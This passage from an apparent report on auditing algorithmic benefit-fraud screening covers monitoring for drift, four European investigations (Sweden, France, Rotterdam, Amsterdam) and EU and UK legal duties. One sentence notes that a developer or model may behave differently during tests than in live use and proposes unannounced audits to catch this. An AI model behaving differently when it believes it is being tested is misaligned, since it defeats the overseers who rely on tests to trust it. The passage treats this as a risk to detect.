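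It would be useful to know that a model holds no information about a group. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to users' politics. If nobody can tell from its activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably doesn't adapt its answers this way. The city is unlikely to get this result for groups A and B, because facts such as irregular income partly reveal a claimant's group. If the activations did reveal the group, the city would still need to find out whether the model used that information, for example by removing it as Karvonen and Marks did. All of this requires white-box access, which a city that rents its model doesn't have.

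### Systems that change after the test

After a test, the supplier may update the model, an official may edit its instructions, or the claims themselves may change. Kroll discusses this last problem as concept drift, which occurs when changes in the world undermine the assumptions behind a system's data.

Earlier, the city's model flagged 5 per cent of claims with steady income and 25 per cent of claims with irregular income, whichever group they came from. Half of group B's 4,000 claims had irregular income. Suppose local employers then put more people on variable hours, and the number rises from 2,000 to 3,000. If the model goes on flagging the same share of each type of claim, it will flag

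(1,000 × 0.05) + (3,000 × 0.25) = 800

of group B's claims. That is 20 per cent instead of 15, although nobody touched the system. Entry 2 of the design record required a review if the figure went above 18 per cent, so the city would catch the change if it calculated the figure every month.

To find out what has changed, the city can keep a fixed set of old claims and resubmit them each month. If the results for those claims stay the same while the overall flag rate rises, the incoming claims have probably changed. If the results for the old claims change by more than random variation would explain, someone has probably changed the system. The city should also run the set through any new version of the model before using it for real decisions.

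A developer or a model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. The best safeguard is to run unannounced tests on live decisions. Someone outside the benefits office, such as the city's auditor, could add invented claims to the normal flow on dates that neither the supplier nor the reviewers know. The auditor should base these claims on real ones so that they look ordinary, keep a private list of them, and make sure that none are paid. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not when, and the supplier's contract should allow the tests.

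Even a modest number of invented claims can reveal a large change. Suppose the auditor submits 25 a month that clearly deserve no flag, and an update makes the system flag 10 per cent of such claims. The chance of catching at least one in the first month is

1 − 0.90²⁵ ≈ 0.93

If the update affected only 1 per cent of these claims, the chance would be 22 per cent, so a rare fault could go unnoticed for months.

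The auditor should also draw a random sample of real decisions, including claims the system didn't flag, and have someone decide them again without seeing the score or the original result. This can reveal mistakes in kinds of claim that nobody thought to make up for a test. Appeals can do the same, provided the city records which version of the model and instructions produced each contested decision. If appeals from shift workers double in the month after an update, for example, the auditor can test how the new version handles their claims.

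## Four welfare systems examined from records and outputs

People who investigate real benefit systems get only part of the evidence, whereas every figure about the invented city was available. What they can find out depends on which part they get. Journalists and campaigners have examined four European systems that select claimants for checks. They had the least evidence in Sweden and the most in Amsterdam.

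### Sweden: outcomes without the model

Swedish parents who stay at home with a sick child can claim a temporary allowance, and the Social Insurance Agency has used a model to choose which claims to investigate. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports first asked about the agency's risk scoring in October 2021, and the agency refused its requests for three years. When the reporters requested figures that the agency had already printed in its annual reports, it replied that they were confidential.

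The reporters eventually got their data from ISF, the body that supervises the agency, which released the file behind its report on the model. ISF had studied the model in 2018 and concluded that it failed to treat people equally. Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed the file, which covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 and recorded whether each one found a mistake. The model had selected 5,082 of the cases, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random.

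The random cases made the analysis possible. Men made up 43.94 per cent of them, so the reporters estimated that about 429,600 of the year's 977,730 claimants were men. In the same way, they estimated how many people in each group had made mistakes, then compared these totals with the model's selections. Lighthouse Reports gives the following ratios, where 1 means equal treatment.

| Groups compared | Chance of a flag | Chance of a flag for people who made no mistake | Share of flags that found a mistake |
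|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | Over 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below to above the median | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

The agency could defend the differences in the last three rows by pointing out that its flags were right more often for the groups it flagged more. That defence doesn't work for women, because flags on women were slightly less accurate than flags on men, and women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men.

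The investigation also exposed two value judgements outside the model. After ISF's criticism, the agency wrote a fairness procedure. A group fails the first step if its share of the model's selections is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Groups that pass need no further check. Women would pass easily, since they made up 56 per cent of the random sample and about two-thirds of the model's selections. Men's share could fall from 44 to about 22 per cent under this rule, which would mean the model chose about 3.5 women for every man. By setting these limits, the agency decided that this much inequality needed no explanation.

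The other judgement is what counts as "fraud". The agency tells the public that parents defraud this scheme of 800 million kronor a year. It bases that figure on a random sample of claims, counting every claim with two or more wrongly paid days as deliberate without investigating anyone's intentions. By that standard, nearly a quarter of the faulty claims are fraudulent. With a cut-off of four days, the figure would be just over 6 per cent. The agency wouldn't say why it chose two, because the answer might help fraudsters.

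Because the reporters never saw the model or a list of its inputs, they couldn't say why it selected so many women. Their data were seven years old, and they couldn't combine characteristics to study groups such as women with a foreign background. The agency didn't dispute their analysis but argued that being selected is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. If so, it is unclear why the agency needed a fairness procedure.

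Amnesty International (2024) reviewed the method and called on the agency to stop using such systems immediately. Sweden's data protection authority began intervening in June 2025, and the agency has since discontinued the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*.

### France: source code and a published design record

CNAF, the French family benefits agency, pays about 13.8 million households and scores them every month for the risk of a large overpayment. Inspectors work from a list ranked from highest score to lowest. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of earlier versions of the scoring system and published its analysis on 27 November 2023. Le Monde and Lighthouse Reports published theirs a week later.

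The code was simple enough to read. According to a question in the Assemblée nationale, each variable had a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, and the program added these up and converted the total into a score from 0 to 1. The AI Incident Database records that the 2014 version gave higher scores to single parents, particularly after a recent divorce, and to people on a disability allowance. The code couldn't show how often the model was wrong about these groups. CNAF couldn't have known either, since it confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias.

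In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that ten more had joined by January 2026 and that the national ombudsman had sent the court an opinion supporting the claim of discrimination. On 15 January, CNAF published the code of a new model it had just put into use. Five days later, it filed a brief that still defended keeping the current code secret.

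The code came with a real document similar to the invented city's entry 2. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) defines the target outcome as an overpayment totalling at least €600 and lasting at least six months. The agency considered alternatives and explains why it ignores underpayments when choosing cases. It estimates that 60 per cent of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 per cent of underpayments. This supports the choice, but underpayments still make up a quarter of the money that CNAF's checks correct, so ignoring them disadvantages claimants who are owed money. The invented city weighed the same interests and made the opposite choice.

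CNAF also states that it keeps a sensitive input only if benefit law explains the input's link to overpayments. Under this rule, it dropped the claimant's sex and address but kept the presence of a child over 19, because such children often start earning and parents forget to report it. It dropped nationality as too sensitive, even though the law treats foreign claimants differently. It trained the model on 12,000 randomly selected cases, which avoids the city's problem of learning from caseworkers' suspicions.

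The annex lists an odds ratio for each variable, which is the number by which that variable multiplies the odds of a large overpayment. For households that receive more than €250 a month in the top-up for low earners, the ratio is 2.7 in the part of the model that covers older payments. A household that would otherwise have a 10 per cent risk therefore has a 23 per cent risk, because its odds rise from 0.11 (1 to 9) to 0.30.

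An internal study from October 2025 compared claimants in the top 5 per cent of the new model's scores with all claimants. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) lists the groups that were overrepresented in the top 5 per cent, including single mothers, people from outside the EU and couples with at least one foreign partner, although the model uses neither sex nor nationality. CNAF says in its published note that it analysed indirect discrimination and found the model justified, but that section contains no figures for any group.

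According to La Quadrature du Net, CNAF told the court that its study was neither reliable nor significant. The plaintiffs replied that the study covered every claimant, and they quoted minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, according to which inspectors check nearly all the cases in the top 1 per cent. This is good evidence that the scores matter in practice, but it doesn't prove that the same groups are over-represented among the people inspectors visit, because inspectors also consider other information and plan their routes. CNAF has promised to measure this.

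The plaintiffs' brief goes further and treats nearly every variable that raises a poor household's score as direct discrimination. CNAF accepts that its model selects low earners more often than wealthy people, but responds that most of the benefits at risk go to low earners and that random checks would fall harder on people with no income. Its ethics committee was more concerned, and warned in its minutes that a debate about switching to random checks would be hard to avoid (CNAF, 2025).

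CNAF used the previous model from late 2019 until the end of 2025, so it was the version in force when the agency refused to stop the scoring. The plaintiffs still hadn't seen that model's variables at the end of January 2026, when the written phase of the case was closing. They expected a hearing in the spring. The new model was still in use in April, when CNAF (2026) described it to the press.

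### Rotterdam: the model, its code and its training data

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Lighthouse Reports (2023) examined the model with Wired. After nearly two years of requests, the city handed over the source code, internal evaluations and finally the model. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found that the city had accidentally left the data in the file containing the charts.

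With a working model, the reporters could run both kinds of test on all 315 inputs. They compared the scores of real groups, then ran paired tests by changing one characteristic throughout the file. Lighthouse Reports found that parents were almost 1.7 times as common among the high scorers as in the whole file. When the reporters changed every record to that of a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other facts that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

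The two tests also differed for sex, but in the opposite direction. Women's average scores were 0.01 higher than men's in the real file, but changing only the recorded sex to female raised scores by nearly 0.02. Some other difference, possibly women's better Dutch, offset about half of the penalty. A city that compared only group averages would have underestimated how much its model penalised women.

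Language had a larger effect. A copy of the file that listed everyone as speaking poor Dutch produced 2.22 times as many flags as one that listed everyone as speaking it well. When the reporters changed several characteristics together, an invented migrant mother was more than five times as likely as an invented single Dutch man to be flagged.

City staff had chosen these inputs, including caseworkers' comments on claimants' appearance. They had also labelled both honest mistakes and deliberate violations as fraud. The model used a numerical code for each recipient's language, and people with the code 0 scored high unusually often, but the city admitted it didn't know what 0 meant.

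The training data had obvious faults too. Age affected the score more than any other input, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Some cases came from anonymous tips or campaigns against particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

Somebody had written a script to check whether the model selected too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it never used the script, and its handbook for data scientists didn't mention it. An auditor who found the script in the code might easily have assumed that the city ran it.

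The reporters didn't have the outcomes of the old investigations, so they couldn't repeat the Swedish analysis to check whether the model was wrong about women more often than about men. The city's own evaluation rated the model 50 per cent better than random selection. The city's random checks found a violation in 21 per cent of cases, so the model would find one in about 31 per cent. One expert who saw the accuracy curve called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems a little harsh, but the improvement is small for so much intrusion.

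Rotterdam accepted the findings and agreed that language was an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It had already suspended the model in 2021, after changing the inputs four times without removing the bias. It would not share details of the replacement it was planning. A Delft thesis, *The Mathematical Validation of AI* (2025), used the disclosure to replicate and extend the model.

### Amsterdam: from a fairness definition to a failed pilot

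Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, with the earlier Dutch scandals in mind. The model would screen new welfare applications in place of caseworkers and send the doubtful ones to investigators. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher success rate and no bias against vulnerable groups. It gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw its design documents, several versions of the model and test results from each stage.

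The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous applications, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out sex, nationality and postcode. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so more than half of the training cases were ones the city thought deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of the joint article, describes how the city consulted Deloitte, its own data protection officer, and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. Deloitte and the officer approved. The council persuaded the city to drop age and several other inputs. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the project because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

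Officials then had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results under four definitions.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flags as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

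The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure, but harder on everyone else by the other three. The city chose the third measure because needless investigations harm people and it wanted to spread that harm evenly across groups. It rejected the second because it saw it as a measure of efficiency.

Officials may not have noticed that the choice allowed non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation to face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged than Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had met its goal exactly and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group, the risk for these applicants would have been 28 per cent (15 ÷ 53) if they were Dutch and about 37 per cent (15 ÷ 40) if they were not, which would have been unfair by the fourth measure.

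No model that makes mistakes could have satisfied every measure. If a model flags the same share of two groups, and the same share of its flags are wrong in each, then it wrongly flags the same share of each group's members. But if a smaller share of one group needs no investigation, each of those people is more likely to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. That is too strong, since a poor model can sometimes improve on several measures at once, but the city did run into this trade-off.

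The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged cases with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. By contrast, they wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch people.

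The developers reweighted the training data to correct the model. In an invented example of how this can work, the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. The developers count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, so both groups contribute about 50. They then weight the remaining Western cases down and the remaining non-Western cases up, so that nationality no longer correlates with deserving investigation in the weighted data.

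On the old applications, this correction nearly eliminated the gap in how often Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants. The city had corrected only for nationality and hadn't looked at parenthood. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

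The City of Amsterdam nevertheless wrote in its public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it picked out cases better than staff did. From June to August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The pilot contradicted both claims. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, with hardly any improvement in accuracy. Its bias had also reversed, making it more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and it was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

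The excess flags probably came from the training file described in the design documents, in which more than half the cases deserved investigation. A model trained on such a file tends to score ordinary applicants too high, and the city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has explained the reversal, though some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had included 800 women and 800 men, for instance, and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the women and 12.3 per cent of the men, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would have run from about −0.7 to 6.1 percentage points. Published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which makes the comparison with staff less certain.

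The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, though he conceded that the city couldn't say for certain that the model didn't discriminate. In late November 2023, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with so much bias. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

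Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch applicants the city had already measured. It promised a report on human bias, then postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said the return to caseworkers was a decision too. He has a point, because the caseworkers' process would also have failed the standard the alderman set for the software.

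Even here the reporters never saw individual cases, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing them. Instead, the city ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back totals. It couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some totals differed from those in its own bias report. The reporters found no sign of manipulation, but they had to trust the city's numbers. In its reply, the city confirmed that it hadn't examined parenthood and said that national law obliges municipalities to punish claimants.

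### What each kind of access was worth

| System | What investigators had | What they could establish | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Outcomes of 6,129 investigations, some of them random | How often the model wrongly flagged each group | The inputs, and why the gaps arose |
| France | Code of old versions, then the current code, its design record and a list of over-represented groups | Which facts raise a score, and the agency's reasons for its target | The model used from 2019 to 2025, and error rates for each group |
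| Rotterdam | Model, code and training data without outcomes | How much each input changes a score | Whether the model was wrong about some groups more often |
| Amsterdam | Design documents, model versions and group totals from three stages | What the city meant by fairness, and how the result changed in live use | Individual cases, and why the bias reversed |

Investigators with more access could not always answer more questions. The Swedish reporters could measure wrongful flags without having the model. The Rotterdam team could not, even though they had the model running on their own computers.

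Records explained test results best in France. The internal study found that people with low incomes and large benefits were overrepresented among the high scorers, and the design record largely explains why. An overpayment of €600 over six months averages €100 a month, which is far more likely when someone receives large benefits under complicated rules. The records were misleading where they described intentions or early tests. Amsterdam's register entry was out of date by the end of the summer, and CNAF's accurate statement that it had left out sex and nationality could easily reassure a reader who hadn't seen the study. None of these investigations traced a gap to a single choice by retraining the model, as the American tax researchers did, although Amsterdam's reweighting came close.

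We can't infer from these four cases how common biased welfare systems are. Journalists and campaigners investigated systems they already suspected, and a newsroom has little reason to spend two years on one that turns out to have no problems. Lighthouse Reports sent requests to dozens of cities, and at that stage only Rotterdam gave it the model, code and documents it wanted. La Quadrature du Net is also a party to the lawsuit it reports on. The Lighthouse analyses are more trustworthy than the selection of cases, because academics reviewed the methods and the reporters published code and data that others can check.

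Amsterdam is a partial exception, since the reporters chose it for having followed most of the usual advice. Its failure is good evidence that a model can pass a bias test on old applications and fail one on new applications a year later, but one pilot of 1,600 applications can't show that every model that passes the first test would fail the second.

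## What European Union and United Kingdom rules require

European law already requires some of the records and tests that the invented city produced voluntarily, and will soon require more. These requirements expose a value judgement only if somebody has to state the choice and the statement reaches people who can object. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their choices in detail, but mostly for regulators. Some older and much shorter national rules require less detail, but it must be given to the people affected.

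### When the AI Act's duties start

The AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, score creditworthiness or assess whether people qualify for public benefits, so the Act very probably covers the city's model. The Act generally does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, as in Colorado.

The main high-risk duties do not apply yet. For stand-alone systems like the city's, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

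Systems already on sale when the high-risk duties begin have longer to comply. If a company starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027, the duties won't apply to it until the company significantly changes its design, and new copies can be sold in the meantime. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The city could therefore run model 1.2 unchanged for almost four more years before the Act required any documents about it.

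### The developer's technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider (the developer) to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents. Much of the list resembles a datasheet or a model card, but one paragraph also covers design choices. Here is how that paragraph compares with entry 2 of the city's design record.

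| What entry 2 states | What Annex IV requires |
|---|---|
| The target outcome | What the system is "designed to optimise for" |
| The reasons | The rationale and assumptions behind key design choices |
| The alternatives rejected | Nothing, except decisions about certain technical trade-offs |
| The expected effect on groups | Accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable risks of discrimination |
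| The welfare rights adviser's disagreement | Nothing |
| Who proposed and approved the choice | Nothing, though the people responsible must sign and date the test reports |

The clause on trade-offs covers only the technical solutions a provider adopts to meet the Act's requirements. It would cover giving up some accuracy to make a system easier to oversee, but it might not cover investigating more honest people in order to correct more payments.

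The timing requirement is also weaker than the one for the city's design record. The provider must finish the file before launch, but not before training, so a developer could choose a target and come up with the reasons months later. The file also covers only the provider's choices, so if the deployer later lowers the threshold, as user M14 did, it won't record why.

Claimants have no right to read this documentation. Under Article 18, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, the provider must keep the file available to national authorities for ten years. Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can get access if they need it for their work. Since the 2026 changes, they have to ask the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, and that authority must obtain the documents from the company if necessary. They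 can still ask the company directly if another law gives them that power.

### When the city becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, as described in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, anyone who changes the purpose of a general system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. A city that rents a general language model and instructs it to score benefit claims would therefore owe the full technical documentation, including a description of training that another company carried out.

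The Act only partly solves this problem. The original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give the city technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which a large developer can do with a sentence in its terms of use. The city would also need a written agreement with the model's supplier specifying the information and access the city needs to comply. The requirement for an agreement has no such exception, so the city has some basis for insisting on it. If the supplier refuses, the lawful course is to use a different model.

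### Data and tests

Article 10 may be the most useful part of the Act for someone checking whether a system was trained to predict the wrong target. It requires developers who train high-risk systems to manage their data in a way that covers "the formulation of assumptions", particularly about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A developer who used healthcare costs as a proxy for healthcare needs would have to explicitly address the assumption that costs reflect needs.

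Developers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any they find. The Act doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use, so Amsterdam's officials would still have had to choose one. But their choice would be recorded, because Annex IV requires the provider to document the metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts and to describe why its performance metrics are appropriate.

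Testing for bias often requires data about ethnicity, health or religion, which EU law otherwise restricts. The new Article 4a allows developers and deployers to use such data for this purpose if nothing else would work and if they follow strict conditions, including deleting the data afterwards. The article expressly creates no duty for deployers to test. It also forbids other parties from accessing the data, which seems to rule out giving the data to an outside tester under this provision. The tester could still ask the city to run the analysis and send back totals, as the reporters did in Amsterdam.

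### Logs that may last only six months

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended, which data led to a match and who verified the result. Because no such minimum applies to benefits systems, the city could argue that a log without the reviewer's name complies. However, an investigator couldn't use that log to find out whether one lenient reviewer had caused a disparity.

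Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. Other laws, especially on data protection, may change this minimum. If the city had kept its logs for only six months, it could have deleted the entry for claim 4417 in mid-November 2026, and with it the record of the tax office's mistake, the lowered threshold and the nine-second review. If people had a year to appeal, a court could reasonably find that six months was too short to be "appropriate".

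The log, too, goes to the authorities rather than to claimants. It is still the best evidence the Act provides of a deployer's own choices, because threshold changes and overrides happen after the developer has finished its documentation.

### The deployer's impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must describe how they will use the system, which groups it may affect, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

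This would require the city to record that honest people in group B might face more investigations, but not to explain why it accepts that. No field covers whether the benefit justifies the harm or whether a different target would have caused less harm, so a deployer can complete the list without recording that judgement.

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, which is mostly open to the public. That summary may be the only part of the Act's paperwork that a claimants' organisation can read without requesting access.

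### An explanation under the AI Act

Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

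The right covers decisions in which a human takes part, which helps claimants. The city couldn't refuse to explain claim 4417 on the grounds that R07 had confirmed the flag. But "the main elements of the decision" would probably be the three changes of income and the late paperwork. Nobody would have to tell the claimant why the city treats late paperwork as suspicious, or that it had considered another target.

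It is also unclear whether anybody can use this right today. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026 and that only three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems were postponed, none of which contains Article 86. However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so a deployer would surely argue that nobody can use the right yet.

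Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decisions, argues in a published opinion that this may limit the article's practical effect, because the right in data protection law takes precedence.

### What the GDPR lets people ask

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 generally forbids basing a decision solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Article 15 gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in such decisions.

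Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its scope depends on how courts interpret that word. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A deployer therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having someone else make the final decision. The city's review times, such as R07's nine seconds, would be important evidence of how heavily its final decisions relied on the automated output.

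The leading case on explanations arose after an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* recounts. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union then had to decide what such information should contain.

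In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (C-203/22), the Court required a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*), so handing over an algorithm isn't enough. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, it may be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

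For claim 4417, the city could write that the system would not have flagged the claim with two changes of income instead of three (a score of 0.31) or with paperwork filed on time (0.25). The claimant would see at once that the city had counted one change three times. This kind of explanation works well for finding factual errors. It also shows that the city counts late paperwork against people, but it doesn't explain why the city does so.

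The word "actually" could also help claimants. The city approved a threshold of 0.38 but applied 0.32, so an explanation that described only the approved threshold would be false. If the deployer claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

Article 35 of the GDPR also requires an impact assessment for risky processing, including systematic profiling that leads to significant decisions. The organisation must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, so somebody has to argue that the purpose justifies the intrusion. That is closer to a value judgement than anything in the AI Act's impact assessment. The organisation must ask the people affected for their views only "where appropriate", and it doesn't have to publish the result.

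### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automated decisions about drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers on suspicion of fraud and deactivated others, sometimes permanently, over low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in the decisions.

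The system operated from 2018 to 2022. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the authority also found Uber had told drivers too little about it. The fine was about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the maximum is 4 per cent. Uber has appealed. In a Reuters story that Euronext carried as *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions* (the title is in dollars), the company denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

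The case shows that regulators will enforce Article 22 on a large scale, but the infringement was the lack of human review. Someone at Uber had to decide how low a driver's rating could fall before they lost their income, and whether to block drivers before or after investigating suspected fraud. Uber could have kept the same cut-off and complied by having trained staff with real authority review each case. The drivers also waited a long time after more than 170 of them complained through a French human rights group in 2020.

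The law behind the fine may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the new text, a company may decide by software alone even if a human could have made the decision. In August 2026, PPC Land described the text as not yet settled. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that have already passed.

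### What platforms must tell their workers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024, written for companies like Uber, goes further in requiring platforms to disclose value judgements. Platforms must tell workers which main parameters their automated systems take into account and how important each one is. A courier could learn, for example, that refusing orders counts for more than customer ratings. The platform must also explain its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment, and a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account. Member States had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

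Platforms must evaluate how their automated decision systems affect working conditions and equal treatment at least every two years. Workers' representatives must take part in the evaluation and receive the results. They can also bring in an expert to examine the systems, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay a proportionate fee for the expert.

The directive doesn't require the platform to explain why refusing orders should matter so much. But it does give the information to people who have a reason to ask and some power to bargain over the answer. An inspector reading an Annex IV file has less reason to care whether couriers can refuse a long trip in bad weather.

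### National rules aimed at choices

The closest thing in European law to a duty to publish a design record comes from a Dutch case about nitrogen pollution from farms. Dutch authorities used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much of this nitrogen would fall on protected natural areas, and relied on the results when granting permits. Environmental groups couldn't check the program's assumptions. On 17 May 2017, the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that the ministers responsible had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time and without waiting for a request. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the program would be a black box to citizens, who couldn't argue with the government on equal terms. The Dutch Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2018 for automated valuations of homes for tax.

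The court required agencies to disclose their choices as well as their data and assumptions, so releasing a spreadsheet doesn't satisfy the judgment. It didn't expressly require them to disclose the alternatives they rejected. The judgment hasn't made disclosure routine either, and reporters spent nearly two years asking Rotterdam for its welfare model. Because judges apply the principle when someone challenges a decision, it does little to help people who don't know that a model selected them.

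Under rules that followed France's Digital Republic Act of 2016, a person who receives an administrative decision based on an algorithm can ask how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where the data came from. The agency must also disclose the parameters and any weights, as applied to that person's case. In claim 4417, the claimant would see weights of 0.10 for late paperwork and 0.04 for each change of income, and could dispute them without working them out from tests.

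These French rights do not extend to legally protected secrets, including some information about the detection of offences. That exception matters most for fraud screening, where the family benefits agency long kept its current scoring code secret. French constitutional judges set a firmer limit in 2018, when they ruled that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. In 2020 they required universities to publish the criteria they had used to select students and to say how far they had used algorithms.

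Finland is more restrictive. Since May 2023, agencies may automate a decision only with rules that officials have set in advance on the basis of law, which excludes models that learn their own rules from old cases. Cases that need individual judgement go to an official. The agency must document the rules and formally approve the system before using it. This approach largely prevents rules that nobody wrote, though people can also put many errors into rules they write by hand, as Colorado's programmers did. The law applies to decisions that settle a case, so a model that only picks claims for a closer look may fall outside it.

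### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. In February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Organisations may now let software alone make most significant decisions, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and have a human intervene. The old restrictions still largely apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

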